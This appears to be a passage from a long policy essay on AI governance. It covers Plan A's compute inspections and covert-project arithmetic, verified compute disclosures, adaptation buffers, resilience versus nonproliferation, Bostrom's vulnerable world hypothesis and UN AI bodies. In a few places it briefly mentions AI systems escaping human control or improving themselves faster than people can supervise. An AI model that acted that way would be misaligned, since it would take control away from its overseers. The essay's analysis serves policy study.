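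Scher and colleagues think the agreement would probably work if states adopted it soon, but that further progress could make it ineffective even with the research limits. Once a model exists that can cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, inspectors would also have to control how people use it, which would be far more intrusive than watching large training runs.

### Plan A and its inspectors

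On July 9, 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different proposal called Plan A. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present it in *AI 2040* as a year-by-year story, which they stress is a recommendation and not a prediction. In the story, developers are on course to build superintelligence in 2030, but in 2029 the United States and China agree to avoid a race and delay it until 2040.

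Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries would be able to verify what those companies were doing, according to a July interview with Kokotajlo by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The plan has no single global regulator. The United States and China would start the arrangement, and every country with a major AI program or an important part of the chip supply chain would eventually join.

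Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the inspections in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centers that both sides could audit. Each government would assume that the other was trying to cheat. Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of monitoring at several billion dollars for the initial hardware, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center.

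Without a central regulator, neither government has to give an outside body authority over its companies, but someone still has to decide which training runs are safe enough. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how to make compute visible to governments but contains no decision procedures. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the wartime cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. That contact would help them settle technical questions, but it does not determine what happens when one government wants to raise a limit and the other refuses.

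The AI Futures Project estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments adopt something like Plan A. Even if they do, Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

### More chips, fewer new algorithms

A developer can improve its models by using more compute or by finding better methods. Anyone who learns the methods can use them, even with very few chips, but extra compute benefits only those who have it.

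Plan A relies on this difference. In the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the plan's authors wrote, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't." The coalition would therefore let declared developers add chips quickly while strictly limiting algorithmic progress. The rules would steer developers toward algorithmic improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks or techniques that work only at large scale.

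The proposal is unusual because it would also publish nearly all AI research. Developers would keep their models' weights and some of their data secret, but the public could see their code, experiments and training methods. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares this with three more secretive options and gives rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak to hidden projects:

| Option | Who could see the research | Share that leaks |
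|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone | about 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside secure sites, with redacted reports for others | about 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who stay on site and cannot communicate with the outside | about 14% |
| Shutdown of large-scale AI research | No new large-scale research to see | none |

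The share is below 100 percent even with total transparency because some progress is in the form of large datasets, which would stay inside the data centers. It is still almost half with filtered transparency because researchers can remember an algorithm when they go home. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members are not security experts and would like security experts to make their own estimates.

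*Total research transparency would be nice* nevertheless favors the option that leaks most, on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater danger than hidden projects. If everything is public, outside scientists can check a company's argument that a model is safe, so regulators do not have to rely on the company's own staff. Companies would also have less reason to race for a better algorithm, because their rivals would see it immediately. The paper describes this openness as the main way the countries would decide what to regulate, since they would see all the research and then discuss whether to ban anything that worried them.

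The plan therefore depends heavily on limiting algorithmic progress at the source, so that publication reveals little that is dangerous. If the limits fail, every hidden project can read the published results.

### How much compute could stay hidden?

Plan A's supporters cite estimates of how much compute governments could account for. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centers that states could declare. Alexander reports an estimate that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips.

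*Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate from the plan's study of covert projects. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. One author adds that this figure does not account for the chance that the project is detected later.

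For the story itself, the authors assumed a hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world would have about 200 million at the start of 2029, and declared AI research would use around half of them. That gives the declared side an advantage of

100,000,000 / 500,000 = 200

Suppose the declared developers reach a dangerous capability and stop there, and the hidden project then needs 200-fold better algorithms to reproduce it with its smaller supply of chips. If efficiency rises sixfold a year and all the gains reach the project, the wait is

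*t* = ln 200 / ln 6 ≈ 3.0 years

The wait varies less than one might expect with the number of hidden chips:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Declared advantage | Wait at 3-fold a year | Wait at 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 500-fold | 5.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 500,000 | 200-fold | 4.8 years | 3.0 years |
| 1,500,000 | 67-fold | 3.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 2,800,000 | 36-fold | 3.3 years | 2.0 years |

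The first and last rows represent 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's compute in early 2029. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, finding all but 200,000 of 2.8 million hidden chips would gain inspectors about a year and a half. Halving the yearly improvement to threefold would gain nearly two years against a project with 500,000 chips. This supports the proposal to limit algorithms as well as look for chips.

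These figures assume, among other simplifications, that all progress leaks. If 67 percent of each year's progress leaked, measured on a logarithmic scale, the hidden project would get a 3.3-fold gain from a sixfold one, and the wait would be 4.4 years. With 14 percent, it would be about 21 years. The hidden project could shorten these waits by making its own discoveries.

The calculation also assumes that sixfold gains continue every year, and Plan A is meant to prevent such gains. If the coalition could hold them to 1.5-fold a year, the wait would be 13 years. Astral Codex Ten reports that, in the AI Futures Project's own, more detailed analysis, a hidden project would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because reaching a decisive advantage is a different goal from reproducing one capability, but they suggest that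 the plan depends on algorithmic progress being far slower than it is now.

The declared side would keep advancing, and if its compute kept growing, the hidden project would fall further behind the newest models. But the hidden project would still reach the old capability on schedule, which is enough for a risk that arises at a fixed level of capability, such as the design of a new pathogen.

Comparing total numbers of chips also leaves out how the two sides use them. Dozens of declared companies would share the 100 million chips, while the hidden project could put everything it had into one model. If the largest declared developer held a tenth of the total, its advantage over the hidden project would be 20-fold, and the wait would be 1.7 years. The wait could also be longer than these estimates, because many algorithms seem to help large training runs more than small ones, so a small project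 might not get the full gain. It would also have fewer chips for the experiments needed to make new methods work.

### Does compute leak?

Chips can still be smuggled. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* reports analysts' estimate that up to 1.5 million have reached China despite American export controls. That is more than ten times the middle estimate for 2024 given earlier, and equal to the median estimate for a hidden project. But the smuggling and hidden-project estimates measure different things, because a smuggled chip may be working in an ordinary Chinese data center, which China could declare under a deal it had joined. The smuggling estimate shows that export controls can miss a great many chips, but not that China could hide as many from inspectors on its own territory.

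A project with 500,000 H100s would also be hard to hide. Based on the earlier figure for 100,000 chips, it would draw about 350 megawatts before cooling, although newer chips need less power for the same work. The AI Futures Project expects that such a project would probably be discovered within a decade. That seems plausible, although the Soviet Union hid the true size of its biological weapons program for longer.

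### Could a small project find a cheaper method?

The most worrying possibility for both proposals is a method so efficient that nobody needs a large data center. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers who can communicate freely will probably find and publish such a method. The critic quoted Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a new approach to come from people experimenting with small models. Byrnes thought tens of thousands of actors might then be able to train a superintelligence. The critic wanted to penalize researchers for sharing such discoveries, as the United States does with some nuclear and radar technology.

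Kokotajlo's group would limit what developers do with large clusters but would not forbid researchers to talk to each other. One member said that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, besides the usual objections to censorship. The same member was open to stricter rules if there were political support and a way to reduce the harm.

Another commenter argued that secrecy would not preserve the agreement between the United States and China, the two governments that matter most. If American and Chinese officials observed each other's laboratories but published nothing, both governments would learn of any very efficient method. Each could then use it secretly, and neither could verify that the other had refrained. Secrecy would still keep the method from criminals, at least for a while.

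The disagreement depends largely on how much algorithmic research needs compute. If most important discoveries require experiments on large clusters, inspectors can see where progress is likely to occur, and the plan's limits have a good chance of working. If a few people with modest hardware can make those discoveries, neither proposal is secure. Scher and colleagues would at least forbid the research, but it would be hard to detect. The evidence described earlier suggests that many past gains did depend on scale, but it is much less informative about methods that nobody has found yet.

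Alexander accepts that such a deal can't last forever. He writes that once universities have enough hardware to train a dangerous AI, an agreement between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few computers. The AI Futures Project would therefore use its decade to solve the safety problem, with help from AI systems about as capable as the best human experts.

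### Building up compute that someone could misuse

Tom Davidson raises a different objection in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Plan A is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster than people can supervise. Davidson worries that if the deal collapsed, such an explosion would happen much faster than it would have without the deal. Under the plan, software progress would pause around 2030, but total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed then, companies would resume the race with 10,000 times as much compute.

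The AI Futures Project's answer, in its scenario *AI 2040*, is "mutually assured compute destruction." If the agreement breaks down, the data centers built since it began are to be destroyed, so that both countries return to roughly their earlier positions. This would remove the extra compute if it worked, but a government that had just lost trust in its rival would have a strong reason to keep its chips, and much of the economy might depend on them by then. Davidson's objection therefore seems serious, though less so if safety research makes good use of the extra compute before any breakdown.

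In a variant that reverses the plan's priorities, states would restrict the supply of chips and let algorithmic research continue. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, notes in *Additional research for Plan A* that this would reduce the buildup of compute and might be easier to enforce. A participant in the announcement discussion guessed that heavy restrictions on chips could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases.

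That guess requires algorithmic progress to slow sharply when chips are scarce. If efficiency kept growing sixfold a year, it would multiply almost 500 billion times in 15 years, and no plausible limit on chips could offset that. Developers need compute for experiments, so some slowing is reasonable to expect, but nobody has tested how much. Restricting chips would also make any hidden cluster more valuable. A hundred thousand undeclared chips would matter little in a world with billions of declared ones, but could be decisive if other countries had dismantled theirs.

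### The effect of Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP makes the absolute size of a hidden project more worrying. A project of the size assumed in Plan A, with 500,000 H100s running at 40 percent of top speed, could perform that many operations in under six days. It could therefore train a model like most of Anthropic's recent ones once it had the methods and data. The 200-fold advantage would protect the world only from models that need far more compute than those.

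This probably shortens the time available for an agreement. The draft agreement's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is less vulnerable to falling costs because it is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶. But Scher and colleagues chose it in 2025 and warned that models trained at that level would become more capable before any agreement took effect.

The disclosure doesn't refute the reasoning behind Plan A, since Anthropic still needs a lot of compute for its research. If finding new algorithms takes far more compute than the final training run, a hidden project can copy published models fairly easily but will struggle to get ahead. That would favor strict limits on what declared developers discover and publish, and weaken the case for total transparency.

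Some critics reject the proposal for a more basic reason. A commenter discussing *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* suggested that most of the dispute with Krier, one of the plan's critics, is about whether superintelligence is real. Someone who expects AI to develop like other technologies has little reason to accept the plan's high cost and the new powers it would give governments over a major industry, however good the inspections are.

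### Verified compute disclosures

A smaller first step would not require a treaty. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 10, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute. A report might separate capabilities research, safety research, and inference for customers. Independent auditors would check the figures, ideally with government support. Lifland would also like companies to publish the figures, but considers the auditing more important.

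The auditors would confirm that the chips they could see were doing the work the company had declared, and that the company had no other chips. Lifland argues that almost any rule to slow AI development needs both checks, even a rule that doesn't mention compute. For example, a company might promise to wait before using a new model in its own research. Auditors could not confirm that it had waited if they couldn't see all of its computers.

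With verified figures, a government could limit the share of compute that a company uses to make its models more capable. Lifland gives the example of a 10 percent cap. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo has suggested that companies might have to reserve 80 percent of their compute for customers, leaving at most 20 percent for research and development.

Such a limit would also restrict the experiments that improve a company's algorithms, which a threshold for single training runs misses.

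Lifland considers this essential because delaying only training runs would create the kind of overhang described earlier, a stock of unused better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold each year, companies could get 36 times as much from the same compute after a two-year delay.

A cap on the share of compute a company spends on research would also stay useful longer than a fixed limit on operations, because cheaper training methods wouldn't make it obsolete. But it would only slow progress. If a company that spent half its compute on research had to cut that to 10 percent, it would lose four-fifths of its research compute. Efficiency gains of sixfold a year would make up for that loss in about 11 months, if research continued at its old pace. The delay would probably be longer, because the company would have less compute for finding those gains.

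The categories would cause arguments. If a company used one of its commercial models to write code for its own research, an auditor would have to decide whether that counts as inference or research. Auditors would also see valuable trade secrets. These are ordinary problems for accountants and regulators, but they would take time to solve.

The disclosures would not cover developers who did not report, so they would offer little protection against a hidden state project or a small group with a cheap method. They would still give governments practice at checking compute before anything larger depended on it. Scher and colleagues likewise want their agreement to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects even the first step to slow China somewhat,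 because much Chinese progress builds on American work.

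## Governing capabilities that are already widespread

Even if an agreement to slow AI succeeded, people would still have the models that developers had already published. Some people think control at the source will therefore fail, so governments should prepare for many people having dangerous abilities. Others think that if mass harm becomes cheap to cause, the world will need a far stronger central authority than any AI agency proposed so far.

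The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* says that methods based on nuclear verification are no longer enough to keep AI from helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, because strong models now run on people's own hardware. Both sides could agree with this.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes the best-known case for preparing for dangerous AI capabilities to spread. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees that AI could help terrorists cause a catastrophe and that the world is not ready. But she thinks trying to stop the spread indefinitely would be ineffective and a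 threat to freedom.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept falling. At first, inspectors could track the large stocks. Eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. She expects the same of controls on AI risks that arise at a fixed level of capability, though she thinks chip controls are much more realistic for risks from the most advanced systems.

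Toner's alternative is to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could teach power grid operators about the coming attacks, get the newest models' abilities into ordinary security software, and plan for recovery. Against biological attacks, they could tighten DNA screening, stockpile protective equipment, and fund vaccines that work against many viruses at once. Toner stresses that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

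Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying the open release of a capability, which Toner supports for limited periods, and testers can lengthen it by recognizing earlier that the capability is coming. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. The randomized trial described earlier, which found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models, suggests that this warning may have been premature. But a premature warning does little harm if people respond with disease monitoring and protective equipment, which are useful in any epidemic.

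Toner acknowledges that adaptation may not work, since several threats could arrive at once or the necessary repairs could take too long. A new technique could also suddenly make models people already have much better at hacking, leaving no buffer in which to adapt. She doesn't expect adaptation to help much against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with adversaries smarter than themselves.

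### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to organize such preparations. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from "a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability." Society can avoid harmful uses, defend against them, or remedy the damage afterward. For attacks on hospitals, police who catch extortionists help with avoidance, well-maintained software helps with defense, and backups and plans for moving patients help with remedy.

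A simple formula shows how the three work together. Let *n* be the number of attempted attacks a year, *s* the share that succeed, and *d* the average damage from a success. The expected damage is then

*D* = *n* × *s* × *d*

If cheaper AI increases the number of attempts tenfold, halving both the success rate and the damage from each success still leaves total damage 2.5 times as high as before. To offset the increase, a country would have to cut the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage from each success by a little over half each. Modest improvements in several places can add up to a large reduction, but a country has to keep making them as long as the capability keeps spreading.

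Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society works out what harm a capability could do, chooses its responses, puts them in place, and then starts again. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on models. They argue that those controls become less feasible as the number of developers grows and block good uses along with bad ones.

### The case for resilience over nonproliferation

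In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that policymakers should reject nonproliferation. They use the term for any policy that limits how many people can get powerful AI, including licenses, bans on open weights and export controls.

Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that a model usually can't tell whether a task is harmful. An attacker who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password may ask a model to summarize the employee's public posts and write a persuasive email. A marketing department might ask for the same things. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work against the attack whether a person or a model wrote the message, so they want most of the effort to go into those defenses.

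They also consider nonproliferation brittle. A country that relies on keeping a model secret can lose its whole defense to one leak or one cheaper training method. If only a few companies may build strong models, many products will depend on the same models and share their flaws. Shared flaws let worms spread through Windows computers worldwide in the 2000s. Some safety research also requires access that only those companies' researchers would have.

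Most of the measures they recommend would be useful however AI develops. These include protecting a free press, hiring technical experts into government, requiring companies to report incidents, and protecting whistleblowers. They also favor open models and competing regulators, but acknowledge that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one were ever built. They think policymakers should pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

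*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, estimates that restrictions can delay wider access by a few months at most. The paper accepts that such a delay can help defenders, and it doesn't object to testing before release if governments do it well. But a government that tried to delay access for longer would have to restrict open models, then ordinary paid access, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

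They point out that programs that automatically find software flaws have outperformed people for years, and that anyone could download them. Defenders adapted without emergency powers. That precedent is encouraging, but Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in building attacks, and the slow repairs under Project Glasswing suggest that defenders need more than good tools.

Kapoor and Narayanan explain that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislatures, agencies, companies and local authorities to act together over many years, which the US government in particular does badly. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, and many people find it satisfying to put the burden on the companies that created the risk. This difficulty also counts against Kapoor and Narayanan's own proposal, which depends on preparation and may fail if governments are too slow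 to prepare.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most influential argument for the opposite conclusion in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilization that invents it.

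Bostrom's main example starts with Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom supposes that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have to tell them why. The US government could ban nuclear physics, but students would try to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would still make the discovery. It could confiscate glass, but pieces would remain everywhere. Sooner or later some people would destroy cities, out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

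The general argument has six premises:

1. If technology keeps advancing, it may become easy for a small group to cause mass destruction.
2. In a large population, a few people would do so whatever the punishment. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual."
3. Nobody can reliably keep the knowledge and materials from all of these people, or change all their minds.
4. No defense would arrive in time to keep the damage bearable.
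5. The remaining option is to stop every attempt in advance, which requires extremely effective policing.
6. A single state that fails to do this endangers all the others, so a global authority must be able to compel it.

Bostrom defines mass destruction as the death of at least 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether such a technology exists, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. He also discusses technologies that give states an incentive to strike first, that lead millions of people to each do a little damage, or that cause a disaster by accident. Falling costs matter most for the technologies on his list that make destruction available to almost anyone.

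The second premise depends on large numbers. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is in the residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of about 8 billion. If 8,000 people each made one attempt and a single success would be a catastrophe, the police would need a 99.9987 percent chance of stopping each attempt to have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all.

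For the third premise, Bostrom argues that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by only about 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people, a billion or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is also unknown. If that number is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range of three to six powers of ten, then halving the number of potential attackers, a change of 0.3 of a power of ten, would prevent devastation in only 5 to 10 percent of cases.

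To show what the necessary policing might involve, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. It would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, so he considers building it in advance and keeping it on standby.

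An agency that counts chips would be far too weak to govern capabilities that are already widespread. The authority Bostrom describes would have to override a state that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy. He presents his argument as one reason for such powers and leaves open whether they would be desirable overall. He would start with partial measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

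### Objections to the argument

Bostrom acknowledges that a despot could use the tags to prevent a rebellion, and that a bad world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, add that whoever decides what counts as a threat to humanity may present their own interests as everyone's. They warn that a global security elite could run the system as an extension of existing international hierarchies. This is a serious problem for premise 6, because one superpower imposing its will on everyone else would, in theory, satisfy Bostrom's argument.

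In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests that surveillance could create the people it is meant to stop. He argues that totalitarian rule radicalizes some of its victims, like the physicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after seeing Red Guards kill her father. By Bostrom's arithmetic, this would matter less than it seems, because doubling the residual would also change the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. It would matter much more for ordinary terrorism, where doubling the number of attackers would roughly double the number of attacks.

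The policing also seems unlikely to work. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 each day, officers would have to check 80,000 false alarms a day while looking for 8,000 people in total. Most of those 8,000 would look innocent until they began to prepare an attack. Governments have failed for half a century to agree on inspections for biological weapons, so they seem unlikely to agree on cameras around everyone's neck before a disaster happens. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance so that researchers know which ones to avoid, but a good map would also help attackers find the dangerous ones.

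The fourth premise, about defense, is probably the weakest. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) contrasts Bostrom's idea with a "Friendly World," in which ruinous technologies are extremely unlikely even without stronger policing, and he takes both possibilities seriously. He observes that whether a technology is ruinous depends partly on the state of the world. A virus that would cause a pandemic in one population may do little in an immune one. People can therefore make the world less vulnerable without controlling who knows what. Nielsen adds that markets supply too little protection, because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it, and he suggests considering a tax on dangerous AI.

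*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is less hopeful about speeding up defensive technology. It points out that this strategy has to work in every relevant field, because an attacker can choose the field where it has failed. For example, good software patches don't protect people from a new biological virus.

How far Bostrom's argument applies to AI depends mainly on how much damage one attack can do. He notes that civilization might well survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but probably not if they could make a disease that kills billions. Cheap hacking tools endanger hospitals, but an attack on a hospital would do far less harm than the death of 15 percent of humanity. Cheap and reliable instructions for causing a pandemic would come much closer to that scale. Even then, it would make sense to start by monitoring laboratories and DNA suppliers,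 which are much easier to watch than 8 billion people.

### Using a buffer, step by step

Suppose a new frontier model can break into the controllers that run pumps and chemical dosing at water treatment plants. Until now, that has taken a team of specialists.

The first step is to detect the ability before the model's release. The developer or a national testing institute can do this if it has access to the model, copies of the controllers and people who understand them. An international body is needed only if the developer's own government does no testing.

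Next, the testers have to warn the controllers' makers and operators, who may be spread across a hundred countries, without telling attackers where the flaws are. This step most needs an international channel, because a company or government would probably warn its allies first and might not warn its rivals at all.

Defenders then need access to the model to find the flaws themselves. The developer can provide it, but somebody has to decide who is a defender. A national institute can vouch for its country's water companies. An international body could do so for a country that has no institute.

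Hardening the targets takes the longest. Manufacturers write patches, and plant operators install them during planned shutdowns. If a controller is too old to patch, the operator can disconnect it from the internet and train staff to run the pumps by hand. National regulators can order all of this. Poor countries may need money from abroad, which a development bank could provide just as well as an AI agency.

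Finally, the developer and governments stop restricting the ability. By then, attackers could use an open model, so a restriction would mostly hinder defenders. Breaking into a water plant remains a crime. Governments might want to agree on when to lift the restriction, but a developer in a country outside the agreement may determine the date by releasing an open model.

### How the buffer shrinks

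A buffer ends when someone publishes or sells a comparable model without restrictions. If a developer of open models can spend a tenth of what the leader spent on a training run, it can reproduce the capability once the training cost has fallen tenfold. The table shows how long that takes at the combined rates given earlier for better algorithms and cheaper chips. The last column assumes that testing, issuing warnings and arranging access take three months.

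| Annual fall in training cost | Length of the buffer | Time left for hardening |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2-fold | 19 months | 16 months |
| 8.5-fold | 13 months | 10 months |
| 14-fold | 10 months | 7 months |
| 71-fold | 6 months | 3 months |

If the water plants need a year to install patches, they finish in time only at the slowest rate of progress. The three months of preparation also take up more of the buffer as progress speeds up, from about a sixth in the first row to half in the last. A six-month delay in open release would therefore be most valuable when costs are falling fastest, although that is also when other developers could most quickly undermine it.

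Real buffers may be shorter than the 13 months in the second row. Most of the estimates given earlier put open models three to ten months behind frontier models. The lag may be this short because open developers also learn from stronger models' answers. For slow work such as replacing old controllers, people would have to start before any model had the ability. Starting that early requires either a good forecast or a willingness to spend money on a threat that may not appear.

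### Networks, incident reports and standards

Most of these steps require cooperation between national bodies more than a central authority. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of government AI safety institutes. Its members have tested models together, partly to learn how much the results depend on the testing method. The network can act quickly because members don't need a treaty to share a test. But it can't make a company hand over a model, so it depends on the access each member's government can demand or negotiate.

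The founding members included Kenya and Singapore but not China, whose companies publish many of the strongest open models. American and British institutes could still test Kimi K3, but a warning before release would have to come from China. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays on whether the American and Chinese governments could coordinate against misuse by terrorists and criminals. The essays come from unofficial talks that experts from the two countries have held since 2019. Such misuse is a promising place to begin coordinating, because neither government would gain from a terrorist attack with a new virus.

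Incident reporting is less developed. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the public AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it mostly contains incidents that journalists noticed. They also complain that very little is known about how attackers use AI. A shared system would need reports from companies and victims, and enough confidentiality that they would be willing to send them. Computer emergency response teams and the CVE catalog show that such sharing can work without an inspectorate.

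Standards bodies are better suited to hardening infrastructure than to responding to emergencies. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a management standard for AI in December 2023. It covers how a company should manage risk, but not whether a particular model is dangerous. Europe's standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline for the technical standards supporting the EU's AI Act. A process that slow can't respond to a new model within a ten-month buffer, but it could set rules for water plant controllers that will be in use for twenty years.

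### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN's two AI bodies, which the General Assembly created in 2025, have the widest membership and the least power. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members and is co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It released a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, covering seven areas from the science of AI to child safety. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

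The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on July 6 and 7, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The second meeting will be in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the new co-chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must first get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These understandings will inform a UN review in September 2027. The first co-chairs reported that governments still disagreed about the scope, priorities and institutions.

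This timetable is too slow for warnings. If testers discovered a dangerous ability the week after the Geneva meeting, an open model could have it before the diplomats met again ten months later. The panel has begun to publish shorter briefs between reports, which may help. The panel could probably do more to build a shared view of the evidence, so that a warning from an American or Chinese institute doesn't look like a trade tactic to everyone else.

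That depends on people trusting the panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, says that governments want scientific assessments that take account of politics, but scientists need to be free of political influence to be credible. Panels on climate and biodiversity have at times managed to do both, and a panel that fails loses its authority.

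### Who gets access

Many governments at the Dialogue were more worried about being left out of AI than about its spread. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reviewed the participants' statements and found no agreement on human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The recurring theme was universal access to AI and the ability to govern it. The article considers this the subject most likely to produce real commitments.

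States with little AI industry have reason to distrust control at the source. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) calls the current approach "security-through-scarcity" and argues that it amounts to enforced underdevelopment. In its view, compute thresholds keep local developers out and make poorer countries depend on services from richer ones. Companies also sell those countries' governments surveillance systems that need no large language model, and the thresholds don't cover these systems.

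The complaint about thresholds seems overstated for the laws now in force. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million at the rental price used earlier, and few developers in poor countries are close to spending that much. The complaint is much stronger against plans that would let only certified states import advanced chips, or that would require monitoring of anyone with more than 16 of them, since a university in Nairobi could reasonably want more than 16. The criticism about surveillance is also fair, because a rule based on training compute does not protect someone whom a small face recognition system has wrongly identified.

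Adaptation can be unequal too. Open models reach attackers everywhere at about the same time, but developers give early access mainly to companies they already know, and only some countries can pay for repairs. Poor countries could therefore face the danger about as soon as rich ones but get protection years later. If an international body offered them early warnings, access to models for defense and money for repairs, they would have a practical reason to join and report what they see. The NPT made a similar offer with civilian nuclear technology.
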